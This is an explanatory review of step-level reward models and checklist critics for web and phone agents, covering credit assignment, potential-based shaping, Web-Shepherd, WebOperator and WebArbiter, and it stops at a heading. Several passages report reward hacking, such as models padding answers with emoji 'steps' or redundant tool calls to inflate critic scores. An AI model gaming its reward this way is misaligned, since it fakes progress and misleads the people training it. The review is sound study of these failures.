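# Step-level reward models and checklist critics for web and phone agents

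## How agents learn from outcomes and from steps

A web or phone agent is an AI system that operates software as a person would, by reading the screen and then clicking, typing or scrolling. Most run on a language model that also accepts images. Developers usually begin by training the model to imitate recorded examples. Many then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, each attempt earns a numerical reward, and training makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely. The reward is usually a single number for the whole attempt, 1 if the agent accomplished the task and 0 if it did not. A step critic, also called a process reward model (PRM), is a separate model that scores individual actions within the attempt. Researchers developed the idea for mathematical reasoning in 2022 and 2023, and by 2025 several groups were building step critics for browsers, phones and desktop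 computers.

### The agent and the screen

Suppose an agent is told to buy a kettle for under £40 without signing up for anything. It starts from an observation of the screen, which can take several forms. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists screenshots, text that software has read from the image, snapshots of a web page's code, and the accessibility tree, which is the structured inventory of buttons, fields and labels that browsers and operating systems keep for screen-reading software. The agent then takes an action, such as clicking at some coordinates, typing text, scrolling or dragging. The website or app responds, the agent receives a new observation, and the loop repeats.

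A step is one action together with the screens before and after it. A run, or trajectory, is the whole sequence of steps in one attempt. In discussions of training, the model that chooses the actions is called the policy. It works from more than the current screen. For example, *PRO-CUA* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the policy the instruction and every earlier thought and action, but only the latest screenshot, because images take up so much memory.

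The kettle task might take five steps if the agent makes no mistakes. The agent searches for "kettle", filters the results to under £40, puts a £32 kettle in the basket, picks "check out as guest", and places the order with an address and card stored in the browser. Real tasks take more steps, and Hu and colleagues give a range of 50 to 200. At the end, a program with access to the shop's records could check that an order exists, that the kettle cost less than £40 and that no new account has appeared. The result of that check is the outcome reward. The steps before the last receive no reward of their own, whereas a step reward is a score for one action.

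### What a single reward teaches

A reward of 1 is hard to interpret without knowing how common it is, because almost every run on an easy task earns it. Training therefore uses the advantage, which is how much better a run or an action scored than some baseline. A positive advantage makes the actions more probable and a negative one makes them less probable. The further the advantage is from zero, the larger the change.

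Two algorithms are standard for agents, and they differ mainly in where the baseline comes from. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) trains a second model to predict, from any point in a run, how much reward is still to come. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced the alternative, gives two complaints about this. The second model is typically about as large as the policy, and it is difficult to make accurate at every point when only the end of the output carries a reward. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) does without it. The policy attempts the same task several times, and the group's own average serves as the baseline:

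advantage of a run = (its reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Here are four attempts at the kettle.

| Run | What the agent did | Outcome reward | Advantage of every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Searched, filtered, opened the delivery-policy page, went back, added a £32 kettle, chose guest checkout, ordered | 1 | +1.73 |
| B | Searched, filtered, added the kettle, created an account, ordered | 0 | −0.58 |
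| C | Searched, filtered, added the kettle, chose guest checkout, stopped without ordering | 0 | −0.58 |
| D | Searched, filtered, added the kettle, then went to and fro between basket and product page until time ran out | 0 | −0.58 |

The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Run A's advantage is therefore 0.75 ÷ 0.433, or about +1.73, and the other three runs each get −0.25 ÷ 0.433, or about −0.58. (Some implementations use the sample standard deviation, which gives +1.5 and −0.5.) GRPO then assigns each run's advantage to everything the policy produced in that run. In run A, the pointless visit to the delivery policy gets +1.73, the same as placing the order. In run C, every click gets −0.58, although none was wrong and only the last one was missing. Working out which steps caused a run to succeed or fail is called credit assignment. An outcome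 reward doesn't identify those steps, so the policy can learn which ones matter only through chance differences between many runs.

Repeating a task partly removes misplaced credit and blame. All four runs searched for a kettle, and the pushes on that step cancel: 1.73 minus three times 0.58 is zero, allowing for rounding. Over enough runs, the pushes on a detour will also cancel if it appears equally often in good and bad runs. Sullivan and Koller (2025) proved that, under mild assumptions, GRPO with an outcome reward already includes an implicit step reward. The difficulty is collecting enough runs when each has dozens of steps and a live website responds slowly.

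Outcome rewards work worst on hard tasks. *VeriGate* (2026) points out that if all four runs in a group fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the agent learns nothing from the group. A rare success, by contrast, gets a large advantage. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to tasks where nearly all attempts have the same outcome. With the group size of 64 used in *DeepSeekMath*, a single success gets an advantage of about +7.9. If that run took three detours and succeeded by luck, the detours get the same advantage as the useful steps.

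### Step scores in mathematics

The remedy came from maths, where steps are easy to see because a language model writes its solution line by line and a reader can mark each line. Uesato and colleagues (2022) compared marking lines with marking final answers on grade-school problems and found similar final performance. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, repeated the comparison at OpenAI with a stronger model and harder problems. Their labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral, producing 800,000 labels across 75,000 solutions. Their critic scored each solution by the probability that every step was correct.

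Lightman and colleagues used the scores for best-of-n selection, which samples many solutions and keeps the one the critic rates highest. They solved 78.2% of a 500-problem test set this way. On fresh science and mathematics exam questions, the step critic picked a right answer 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% for a critic trained on final answers and 61.3% for a majority vote. The two critics' training sets were not comparable, but a smaller experiment that used the same solutions for both kinds of label also favoured step labels. They did not train the solver on the critic's scores, so their results are not direct evidence about reinforcement learning.

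Human labels at that scale are expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) generates labels automatically. From each intermediate step, a model writes eight continuations to the end, and a program compares their final answers with the known one. In the version used for training, a step counts as good if at least one continuation reaches the known answer. Lightman's labellers judged whether the step itself was right and reasonable, whereas this method tests whether the model can still succeed from it. A mistake that the model usually corrects later will therefore be labelled good.

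Wang and colleagues used the scores to train Mistral-7B with PPO. A reward after every step raised its accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and from 28.6% to 33.0% on the harder MATH set. PPO with an outcome critic reached 81.8% and 31.3%. Step rewards therefore added about two percentage points over the outcome critic, and most of the improvement came with either kind of reinforcement learning.

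### When approved steps pay better than finishing

GRPO can use step scores alongside the outcome. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) trained a tool-using agent to edit film trailers. They compare each step's score with the scores at the same position in the group's other runs, normalise as before, multiply by a weight and add the result to the outcome advantage.

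At the third step of the kettle runs, run A opened the delivery policy, which a sensible critic scores 0, while B, C and D added a suitable kettle, which scores 1. The step advantages are −1.73 for A and +0.58 for the rest, which are the outcome advantages with their signs reversed. When the step advantages are given a weight of 0.5, as Zhao and colleagues did, the combined advantage is still +0.87 for the detour and −0.29 for the correct additions. The critic has halved the error, but only a weight above 1 would give the correct additions the higher advantage.

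Relying more heavily on the critic can reward an agent for taking extra steps instead of finishing the task. In the simplest scheme, every approved step earns 1 and a run's return is the total. The five-step purchase earns 5, or 6 with the outcome reward. Another run searches, filters, and then opens eight kettles under £40 to read about them. The critic could reasonably approve each step, so this run earns 10 without buying a kettle. If GRPO compares just these two totals, the purchase gets an advantage of −1 and the browsing gets +1. A larger outcome reward helps, but with 30 steps allowed, it must exceed 25 for the purchase to outscore the longest possible browsing run, and at that size the step rewards have little influence.

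In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on MATH with PPO, adding a step critic's raw scores to the reward for a right answer. The model learned to add extra "steps" after its solution, each consisting of a single word or an emoji. The critic scored these steps low, between 0.12 and 0.20 in the paper's example, but the scores were positive, so each extra step increased the return. The return in that example was 146.42, of which a correct answer could contribute only 1. The model ended up less accurate than one rewarded only for right answers.

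Averaging the step scores instead of adding them only partly stops a model from raising its score with extra steps. A run with four good steps and one bad one averages 0.8, and adding fifteen harmless steps raises the average to 0.95. *ScalePRM* (2025) documents models that split simple operations into needless sub-steps for this reason. In *Stop Summation* (2025), an unsuitable baseline had the opposite effect. It penalised solutions with many steps, and the model ended up writing a single enormous step.

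The trailer-editing agent had the same problem, so it is not limited to mathematics or to naive totals. When step rewards had a fixed weight, they kept rising during training while task completion and outcome scores fell, as the agent reasoned at excessive length and made redundant tool calls. It finished below outcome-only GRPO on three of four kinds of task. Zhao and colleagues then kept the weight at 0.5 for the first 20 updates and lowered it to zero over the next ten. The overall score rose to 0.447, compared with 0.413 for outcome rewards alone. Most of the benefit came on the longest tasks (0.293 against 0.201), where runs averaged more than 60 turns, while outcome rewards alone remained competitive on the shorter ones. This is one model and one kind of work, but the result fits the arithmetic above, in which a single score gives less information about each step as runs get longer.

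### Added rewards that leave the best policy alone

Padding was a problem in reward design long before language models. Randløv and Alstrøm reported in 1998 that a simulated cyclist, rewarded for riding towards a goal and not penalised for riding away, rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres near the start. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a football robot that gets a bonus for touching the ball, so it "vibrates" against the ball and never shoots.

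Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the condition that rules such behaviour out. Assign every state of the environment a number Φ, its potential, which can be any rough measure of how promising the state is. Then pay for each step the change in potential:

F = γΦ(new state) − Φ(old state)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number at or just below 1 that makes later rewards count for slightly less. Over a run of T steps, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state). *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) states that, for runs of finite length, every final state must have potential zero. The total is then −Φ(first state) whatever the agent did, so all policies gain or lose the same amount and the best one stays the best. Klassen's lecture slides (2016) give the same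 result for individual actions. Shaping lowers the long-run value of every action in a state by Φ(state), so it cannot change their order.

For the kettle, let Φ be 0 on the home page, 1 at the search results, 2 after filtering, 3 with a kettle in the basket, 4 at guest checkout, and 0 once the run is over, and let γ be 1. The clean purchase receives +1 four times and then −4, plus the outcome reward. Run C receives the same +4, then −4 when it stops. Taking the kettle out of the basket earns −1 and putting it back earns +1, while opening eight product pages in a row earns nothing. The agent still gets a signal at the moment it makes progress.

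A critic's raw score rates a single action, usually between 0 and 1, and no later penalty offsets it, so it does not have this form. An agent can therefore gain reward by repeating a loop of approved steps, whereas changes in potential sum to zero around any loop when γ is 1. Ng and colleagues also proved that an added reward of any other form may make a worse policy look best unless one assumes more about the environment. Gao and colleagues' Delta method comes closer to the potential-based form by rewarding the difference between adjacent scores, so the total depends on only two scores however many steps lie between them. Their other method, Clip, caps every step reward at zero. Both methods stabilised training. Clip removes the gain from adding unnecessary steps, but it also lets an agent avoid step penalties by stopping early.

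The guarantee covers only the best policy, which training may never find. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) describes a grid world where PPO learns from rewards a few steps at a time. With γ at 0.99 and potentials that are negative far from the goal, an agent that stands still collects a small bonus at every step, up to a total of about 3.24 over a 324-step run. Under one choice of potential, stepping into lava halfway along the path gives a reward of about +0.5, because the run ends and the potential returns to zero, while the best step towards the goal gives only +0.12. These rewards don't change which policy is best over a full run, but a policy early in training responds to the rewards of the next few steps.

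The exact form is rarely practical on the web because it needs a sound measure of progress for every state, so *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses a looser version. *Tev* (2026) deliberately gives up strict invariance, since under it a failed run that came close earns no more in total than one that never started. Its progress rewards guarantee only that any run that passes the final check scores higher than any run that does not.

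Without a guarantee, the effect of bonus rewards depends on the task. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, had a language model write bonus rewards for small grid-world puzzles. In a puzzle with a key and a locked door, the success rate rose from 2.3% without bonuses to 97.6% with bonuses the model had revised using the results of trial runs. In a simpler puzzle about avoiding lava, the model's first-draft bonuses lowered average success from 64.4% to 38.2%, and results varied widely between repetitions. The researchers also caution that rewarding each milestone (an intermediate state that earns credit) only once stops an agent from collecting the same reward repeatedly, but can still change which runs score highest.

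### What changes on a screen

Step critics for mathematics are trained on problems with a known final answer, where a solution can be restarted from any line as often as needed. For agent tasks, a program can often check the outcome by inspecting a web address, a form or a database record, but agents usually can't return to an earlier step so freely. Labelling a checkout step the way *Math-Shepherd* labels a line of algebra would require finishing the purchase eight times, which could place up to eight real orders in a live shop. A simulated shop can be reset, but live pages change between visits and load at different speeds, so repeating the same click may lead to a different result.

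The screen also hides much of the state. Hu and colleagues note that application memory, network conditions, files and databases matter but do not appear on screen. Two screenshots of an order page can be identical even if one basket holds one kettle and the other holds two, or if the agent unticked "create an account for me" further up the form in only one case. A potential is a function of the state, so a critic that sees only the screenshot cannot compute it reliably.

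There are also many acceptable routes. The agent could sort by price instead of filtering, or go to another shop. A rule-based check that compares each action with a recorded demonstration marks these as errors, so He and colleagues reward any useful action, not only the demonstrated one. Fixed milestones are less strict, but Shang, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* that they can still leave a valid run without credit when it reaches the goal another way. Web-Shepherd, an early critic for browser agents, scores actions against a checklist that a language model generates for the task.

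Most single steps have no automatic test. Shang and colleagues contrast this with programming, where compilers and unit tests catch many faults as they occur. The next screenshot will often confirm that a click registered, but whether it was the right click may depend on what happens several steps later. For example, an agent might enter an email address at a guest checkout and press "Continue". One shop might use the address to send a receipt while another uses it to open an account, and the two pages can look the same until the welcome message arrives.

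## Web-Shepherd: scoring browser actions against a generated checklist

Best-of-n selection suits mathematics because unused solutions can be discarded with almost no loss. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Web-Shepherd* that an agent can't do the same with non-refundable plane tickets, since eight attempts could mean eight bookings. The agent has to choose between proposed actions before carrying one out, so it needs a critic that can score a single action. They trained one for web browsing, called Web-Shepherd, and believe it was the first of its kind.

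Chae and colleagues' argument for checking each step is strongest for purchases, messages and deletions, which are hard to undo. If a task only involves looking something up, the agent can try again without harm. Chae and colleagues cite earlier work by Pan and colleagues in which a model judges a finished run and the agent retries if it failed. The argument also doesn't apply to training on a simulated shop, which researchers can reset. A step critic reduces the risk of a harmful action, but it can still approve the wrong "Place order" click and let the agent buy the wrong item.

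### From a checklist to a score

Web-Shepherd is a language model that both writes the checklist and applies it. Before the run, it receives the instruction and the address of the starting page, and writes a short analysis of the task followed by a list of subgoals, usually three to five. For the kettle task, these might be to search for kettles, narrow the results to those under £40, put one in the basket, and place the order as a guest. Prohibitions such as "without signing up" are harder to include because the list is made up of things to complete.

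When the agent proposes an action, Web-Shepherd receives the instruction, the checklist, the run so far, the current page, and the action with the agent's reasoning for it. It writes a paragraph of feedback and then marks each checklist item Yes, In Progress or No. An item gets a Yes if the proposed action completes it or the agent had already completed it.

The score comes from the probabilities behind these marks. Before a language model writes a word, it assigns a probability to every word that could come next. Chae and colleagues read off the probabilities of Yes and In Progress for each item, counting variants such as "Done" and "Completed" as Yes, and combine them:

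score of an action = average over the checklist items of [P(Yes) + 0.5 × P(In Progress)]

Suppose the agent has searched for kettles and now proposes typing 40 into a maximum-price box. The price limit will take effect only when the agent clicks "Apply". The example calculation below uses invented probabilities.

| Checklist item | P(Yes) | P(In Progress) | Item score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for kettles | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.95 |
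| Narrow the results to under £40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Put a suitable kettle in the basket | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Place the order as a guest | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

The item scores add up to 1.70, and dividing by four gives 0.425. Web-Shepherd makes the whole judgement five times, with some randomness in the wording of its feedback, and averages the results. It scores the agent's other candidate actions the same way, and the agent executes the highest-scoring action.

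Using probabilities avoids ties. If each of four items could earn only 0, 0.5 or 1, there would be nine possible scores, and competing actions would often get the same one. Chae and colleagues measured the effect on their benchmark, where the critic picks an expert's action out of five at each step. When they used a single set of marks without probabilities, the larger version of Web-Shepherd picked correctly at every step in 14.8% of runs. Probabilities from a single judgement raised this to 48.2%, and averaging over five judgements raised it to 63.7%.

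### Expert runs and rejected actions

Chae and colleagues built the training data, the WebPRM Collection, from recordings of people using real websites. Annotators wrote 20 tasks for each site they were assigned from a pool of 50, and recorded themselves doing the tasks. Project managers discarded 15% of the results, which left 851 tasks. The median length was about 5 steps for easy tasks and 20 for hard ones. The recordings didn't include reasons for the actions, so a separate model, Qwen-2.5-VL-72B, wrote a rationale for each action.

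GPT-4o then wrote a checklist for each task from the instruction and the expert's run. Chae and colleagues deliberately kept the items coarse. If an expert applied two filters, the checklist has one item for filtering, so an agent that applies them in the other order loses no credit. This partly solves the problem of multiple acceptable routes, at least when the routes share the same subgoals.

Training the critic also requires examples of bad actions. At each step of an expert's run, Chae and colleagues sampled alternatives from several other policies, including GPT-4o-mini and some small Qwen models, and kept up to five that differed from the expert's action. They report 40,000 step-level preference pairs, but their appendix lists 9,473 expert actions and 30,960 rejected ones. That makes about 31,000 pairs, and 40,000 is closer to the total number of actions.

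In one example, the task is to find the warranty period of a particular MacBook on a retailer's site. The checklist has three items: search for the product, open its page and locate the warranty information. The expert typed the product name into the search box, which was marked Yes, No and No. The rejected action, a click elsewhere on the page, was marked No on all three. If the critic were certain of these marks, it would score the two actions 0.33 and 0. The Yes is generous because the first item also requires starting the search, and the expert had only filled in the box.

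An action that differs from the expert's may still be a good one. Clicking on a search box and typing into it directly are both reasonable first moves, and Chae and colleagues wrote rules to keep such pairs out of the data. The rules mostly compare the type of action and the page element involved, without checking where the action leads. If the expert scrolled down to find a link, any action other than scrolling counts as rejected, even if it would have reached the same page through the menu. Sorting kettles by price when the expert used a filter would probably count as rejected too. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that the filtering "cannot guarantee correctness in all cases". In practice, the dataset treats the expert's action as the correct step, and some of the rejected actions are valid alternatives.

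Web-Shepherd learns to reproduce the written feedback and marks in this material, for both expert and rejected actions. Chae and colleagues trained versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, both small by 2025 standards, and training took about 16 GPU-hours.

### Picking out the expert's action

To test critics without running an agent, Chae and colleagues built the benchmark WebRewardBench, which has 776 steps from 220 tasks. Each step has one expert action and four rejected ones, which the researchers checked by rule and by hand. A critic is right on a step if it scores the expert's action highest, which random guessing would achieve 20% of the time. It is right on a run only if it is right on every step.

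Most of the tasks come from Mind2Web, a collection of recorded browsing on real sites. The rest come from WebArena, a set of simulated sites. The WebArena part is small, with 69 steps and, judging from the published percentages, 20 runs. The 8-billion-parameter Web-Shepherd was right on 95.7% of these steps (66 of 69) and 85% of the runs (17 of 20).

Chae and colleagues compare this 85% with 5% for GPT-4o-mini, or one run out of 20. But Web-Shepherd had a reference checklist supplied with the benchmark, while GPT-4o-mini rated actions from 1 to 5 without one. With the same checklist, GPT-4o-mini and the larger GPT-4o were each right on three runs. The gap is still wide, and it also appears in the 200 runs of the Mind2Web part. The percentages there correspond to 117 correct runs for Web-Shepherd and 19 for GPT-4o, both with reference checklists. When the models had to write their own checklists,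 as they would in use, the figures fell to 88 and 9.

Part of this gap may come from the benchmark's rejected actions, which Chae and colleagues drew from GPT-4o-mini and two Qwen models. When GPT-4o-mini acts as the critic, it therefore has to give lower scores to actions it proposed itself. Without a checklist, it was right on only 5.8% of the WebArena steps, far below chance. Web-Shepherd, by contrast, had been trained on thousands of comparisons between experts' actions and those of similar models.

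Several variations show which parts of the design matter:

- **Checklist and feedback.** Chae and colleagues trained one version of the 3-billion-parameter model without checklists and another without written feedback. Both did substantially worse than the full version.
- **Training objective.** The usual way to train a reward model on preferences is the Bradley–Terry loss. The model gives each action a single number, and training increases σ(r⁺ − r⁻), the estimated probability that the preferred action wins. Here r⁺ and r⁻ are the scores of the preferred and rejected actions, and σ is a function that converts any difference into a value between 0 and 1. A version trained this way on the same data did worse, especially on WebArena, whose sites were not in the training data. Chae and colleagues found that it made poor use of the checklist and responded less to progress on the task.
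- **Amount of data.** With half the training tasks, the share of Mind2Web runs judged correctly fell from 48.57% to 21.54%. With all the tasks but at most one rejected action per step, it fell to 12.79%.
- **Screenshots.** Adding a screenshot to the text of the page usually made the scores less accurate. The best version therefore reads only the accessibility tree.

A checklist also helped some models that had no special training. GPT-4o's accuracy on the WebArena steps rose from 37.7% to 53.6%, but Qwen-2.5-VL-72B's fell from 31.9% to 30.4%.

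### Choosing actions on working websites

A critic could do well on the benchmark without helping an agent complete tasks, so Chae and colleagues also used Web-Shepherd to guide agents on WebArena-lite. WebArena-lite is a set of 165 WebArena tasks in which a program checks the final state. At each step, they sampled 20 outputs from the agent's model, which they left unchanged, and took the five most frequent actions as candidates. Web-Shepherd scored all five, and the agent executed the highest-scoring one.

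| Agent's model | Critic | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | None | 23.64% |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini, no checklist | 15.75% |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini with checklist | 24.24% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Web-Shepherd, 3 billion parameters | 32.12% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Web-Shepherd, 8 billion parameters | 34.55% |
| GPT-4o | None | 31.52% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini with checklist | 26.67% |
| GPT-4o | Web-Shepherd, 3 billion parameters | 36.97% |
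| GPT-4o | Web-Shepherd, 8 billion parameters | 39.39% |

With the larger Web-Shepherd, the GPT-4o-mini agent completed 57 tasks, up from 39 without a critic and slightly more than GPT-4o completed without one. Extra sampling doesn't explain the gain, because the prompted GPT-4o-mini critic also chose from five candidates, and the agent completed only one more task with it. The GPT-4o agent completed eight fewer tasks with the same prompted critic, plausibly because a weaker model was overriding a stronger model's choices.

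Chae and colleagues give no error bars. If the two sets of runs are independent, the standard error of the difference between two of these percentages is about five points. The 10.9-point gain is a little over twice that, so it is probably real. The 4.85-point drop for GPT-4o with the prompted critic is about one standard error and could be chance. Results on individual sites are noisier. With the larger Web-Shepherd, GPT-4o solved 10 forum tasks, up from 6, but 15 GitLab tasks, down from 18.

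Web-Shepherd repeats the test on WorkArena, a set of office tasks on the ServiceNow platform that was not in the training data. GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 9.39% to 15.76% with the larger Web-Shepherd model. On tasks that involved filtering a list, its success rate was zero without a critic and stayed at zero with every critic tested. A critic can only choose among the actions the agent proposes, so it can't help if none of them is right.

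An agent can also use the written feedback to revise its actions. In another experiment on WebArena-lite, whenever an action scored lower than the previous step's, the GPT-4o-mini agent read the feedback and revised the action, up to twice. This raised its success rate from 23.64% to 27.88%, less than half the gain from choosing among five candidates.

Web-Shepherd is also cheap to run. Chae and colleagues put the cost of 1,000 judgements at $4.67 for the smaller version, against $43.57 for GPT-4o-mini and $435.74 for GPT-4o at the prices of the time. An agent that chooses among five candidate actions needs five judgements per step, so 1,000 judgements cover only 200 steps.

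The results in the Web-Shepherd paper show that a trained step critic is better than a prompted one or none at all. The paper does not compare Web-Shepherd with an outcome critic, so it does not measure how much step scores add to judging finished runs.

### Three kinds of error

Chae and colleagues identify three common sources of error. One is that Web-Shepherd can incorrectly predict an action's effect. In one run, the agent needed to scroll down to find a "Save" button, but Web-Shepherd gave a higher score to clicking something already visible. Scrolling is hard for any critic to score in advance because its value depends on what is further down the page.

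Web-Shepherd can also misread the current state by overlooking what the agent has already done. It then gives a high score to an action the agent has just taken, and the agent repeats it.

The third source is the checklist, which Web-Shepherd writes from the instruction and a web address before seeing any of the site's pages. It therefore sometimes includes features the site doesn't have. Chae and colleagues mention a nonexistent filter and a made-up "Customer Reviews" section. If one of the four checklist items for the kettle shop is a price filter the shop doesn't have, even a perfect run can't score much above 0.75. That ceiling alone doesn't change how the critic ranks actions on the same page, since it applies to all of them. The ranking goes wrong when a candidate that looks for the missing filter gets partial credit for In Progress and beats one that opens a £32 kettle.

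In Chae and colleagues' tests, better checklists made scores more accurate, but the critic's own ability limited the gain. Web-Shepherd keeps the same checklist throughout a run, though rewriting it along the way might correct invented items. Checklists have also been criticised more broadly for reducing judgement to template matching, and *WebArbiter* (2026) responds with a critic that reasons in writing about candidate actions.

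### The untested use as a training reward

Chae and colleagues did no reinforcement learning, although the paper's subtitle refers to "reinforcing" web agents. They left it to future work because of the computing resources it would need. When they checked whether the scores follow success, the score rose steadily in 30 successful runs and stayed fairly flat in 30 failed ones. Runs whose last step scored well above their earlier average were also more likely to have succeeded, a pattern they did not find with GPT-4o-mini as the critic. They take this as a sign that Web-Shepherd is less open to exploitation during training.

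That evidence comes from agents whose models stayed fixed. Reinforcement learning would adjust the policy over many updates towards whatever the critic scores highly, including actions it scores highly by mistake. Completed checklist items also keep their Yes, so a score mostly reflects the run's overall progress and only partly what the latest action added. This doesn't matter for best-of-n selection, but adding up the raw scores during training would reward unnecessary steps. Once the agent has a suitable kettle in its basket, three of the four items are complete, and even a pointless scroll should score about 0.75. Rewarding the change in score between steps, much as potential-based shaping does, would largely remove this incentive.

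### WebOperator: the same score in a tree search

Best-of-n selection executes one action at each step and discards the other candidates, whereas *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem et al., 2025) keeps them. Its agent proposes up to three actions on each page, scores them before executing any, and adds them to a queue with the unused candidates from earlier pages. If the current path looks poor, the agent can go back and try one of those earlier candidates. This is a tree search, in which each page is a branching point and each action is a branch.

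Dihan and colleagues compute the scores with Chae and colleagues' checklist formula, but they replace the trained critic with GPT-4o, which they prompt to write the checklist and mark the items. They also show GPT-4o the starting page, which should reduce the number of invented features. They instruct the model to assume that the user is logged in and to leave out login steps, but in their published example, a task about setting a GitLab status, the first of the three items is still to log in. That item doesn't help the critic judge which action is better.

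The system also merges equivalent candidate actions and adds their scores. Two equivalent actions that score 0.4 each become one action with a score of 0.8, which beats a different action that scored 0.5. The merged score therefore depends on how often the agent proposed an action as well as on the progress the critic expects from it.

Because a live page may have changed, WebOperator first tests the return in a separate browser tab. It opens the nearest page it can restore from the URL alone, repeats the remaining actions, and compares each result with what it recorded earlier. If something important differs, it closes the tab and picks another action from the queue.

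Backtracking can't cancel an order, so WebOperator treats actions that permanently change something, which Dihan and colleagues call destructive, differently from safe ones such as scrolling. Before execution, simple rules flag most button clicks and uses of the Enter key as potentially destructive, with exceptions for labels such as "back" and "search". The search generally tries safe actions first, even if the flagged ones have higher checklist scores. After each action, WebOperator checks the browser's network traffic for requests that usually alter data on the server. If it finds any, it discards all the earlier pages and restarts the search from the current one.

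The rules are cautious, and only about 37% of the actions they flagged were destructive. But they treat links as safe, so they would miss a link that places an order, and the check on network traffic would detect it only after the purchase. Postponing a destructive action also doesn't establish that it is the right one. The agent will eventually click "Place order", and whether it has the correct kettle still depends on the scores and on what it has noticed before then.

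WebOperator completed 54.6% of WebArena's 812 tasks with GPT-4o, more than the other systems Dihan and colleagues list. The result is not comparable with Web-Shepherd's 39.39%, which was measured on the smaller WebArena-lite with a simpler agent. WebOperator also rewrites the instruction, rejects invalid actions before execution, and looks up examples from runs other researchers recorded on WebArena's sites.

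Dihan and colleagues added the components one at a time on 155 WebArena-lite tasks. Without tree search, the agent completed 54.84% of the tasks. Plain tree search lowered this to 51.61%. Adding rules for choosing between safe, destructive and final actions raised it to 58.71% (11 more tasks), and rehearsing returns in a separate tab raised it to 60.00% (two more). Revisiting old candidates therefore did not help by itself, and most of the improvement came with rules that sometimes override the checklist score. Dihan and colleagues list the system's dependence on the reward model as a limitation. They did not test the system without that model or with Web-Shepherd in GPT-4o's place, so the checklist score's contribution is unknown.

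## WebArbiter: comparing candidate actions by written reasoning

Web-Shepherd writes its checklist before the run and keeps it, whatever the site looks like. Yao Zhang, Shijie Tang and colleagues object to this in *WebArbiter*, which they presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. They call checklist scoring "brittle template matching" that fails when a page's layout or wording changes, and say it often passes actions that are only superficially correct. Their critic, also named WebArbiter, compares two proposed actions without a checklist. It writes down what matters on the current page, then names the better action.

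### How far the criticism holds

Zhang and colleagues give two examples from GitLab, a site for managing software projects, and a comparison across sites. They don't run a direct test, which would change a page's layout or wording while keeping the task the same.

In the first example, the agent has to create a "milestone", GitLab's term for a dated project goal. One candidate action correctly opens "Issues", where GitLab keeps milestones, and the other takes a detour to "Project information". Web-Shepherd's checklist included the item "Locate Milestone Creation Option in Project Information", so it marked that item In Progress for the detour and No for the correct action. For both actions, one of the other three items was complete and two were not. If Web-Shepherd were certain of these marks, the detour would score 0.375 and the correct action 0.25.

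In the second, the agent has to find a particular merge request (a proposed code change) and reply to its author. It can use the search box or open an unrelated merge request on the screen. Web-Shepherd marked two of five items Yes for opening the unrelated one, including "Review Merge Request Content", and none for searching. An agent that continued from the unrelated merge request could have replied to the wrong person.

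The milestone example resembles an error Chae and colleagues themselves reported, in which the checklist assumes features the site doesn't have. The merge request example shows a drawback of keeping checklist items coarse: if an item doesn't name the merge request, the wrong one can easily satisfy it.

Web-Shepherd's other two common errors, misjudging an action's effect and overlooking earlier steps, don't depend on a checklist, and WebArbiter also makes the first. In a task about viewing a to-do list, it ranked hovering over the link above clicking it because hovering seemed safer, but hovering did nothing. In another task, the agent proposed clicking element 6780 to set the user's status, but the "Set status" button was element 6678. WebArbiter had listed a correct element reference among its criteria and still approved the click, apparently because the agent's explanation matched the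 task. Zhang and colleagues say checklists let through actions that only look right, and WebArbiter did the same here.

Web-Shepherd writes a paragraph of feedback before marking its checklist items, so the WebArbiter paper's description of it as lacking explicit reasoning is overstated. The clearer difference is that Web-Shepherd sets its criteria before the run, while WebArbiter writes new ones at every step.

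### From the page to a verdict

WebArbiter receives the instruction, the accessibility tree of the current page, the starting and current web addresses, and the earlier actions with the agent's reasons for them. It also receives two candidate actions, again with reasons. Its answer has four parts:

1. A summary of the current state, including what the page shows and which controls are available.
2. The criteria for this decision, which Zhang and colleagues call principles, each with a weight.
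3. A comparison of the two actions on those criteria.
4. A verdict naming one of them.

Suppose a £32 kettle is in the basket and the agent proposes either "Create account and continue" or "Continue as guest". WebArbiter might give 50% of the weight to avoiding a sign-up, 30% to getting closer to an order and 20% to using a button that exists. Both actions get closer to an order, so the first criterion decides in favour of "Continue as guest". A prohibition is easier to express as one of these criteria than as an item on a list of things to complete, provided WebArbiter includes it.

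The weights are part of the written reasoning, and no program adds them up. They total 90% in the published milestone example and 110% in the "Set status" example.

The agent chooses among five candidates by running a knockout tournament. WebArbiter compares two at a time and eliminates the loser, so finding a winner takes four comparisons. If its verdicts are inconsistent, so that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the winner depends on the order in which the candidates are paired.

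### Rewarding the right verdict

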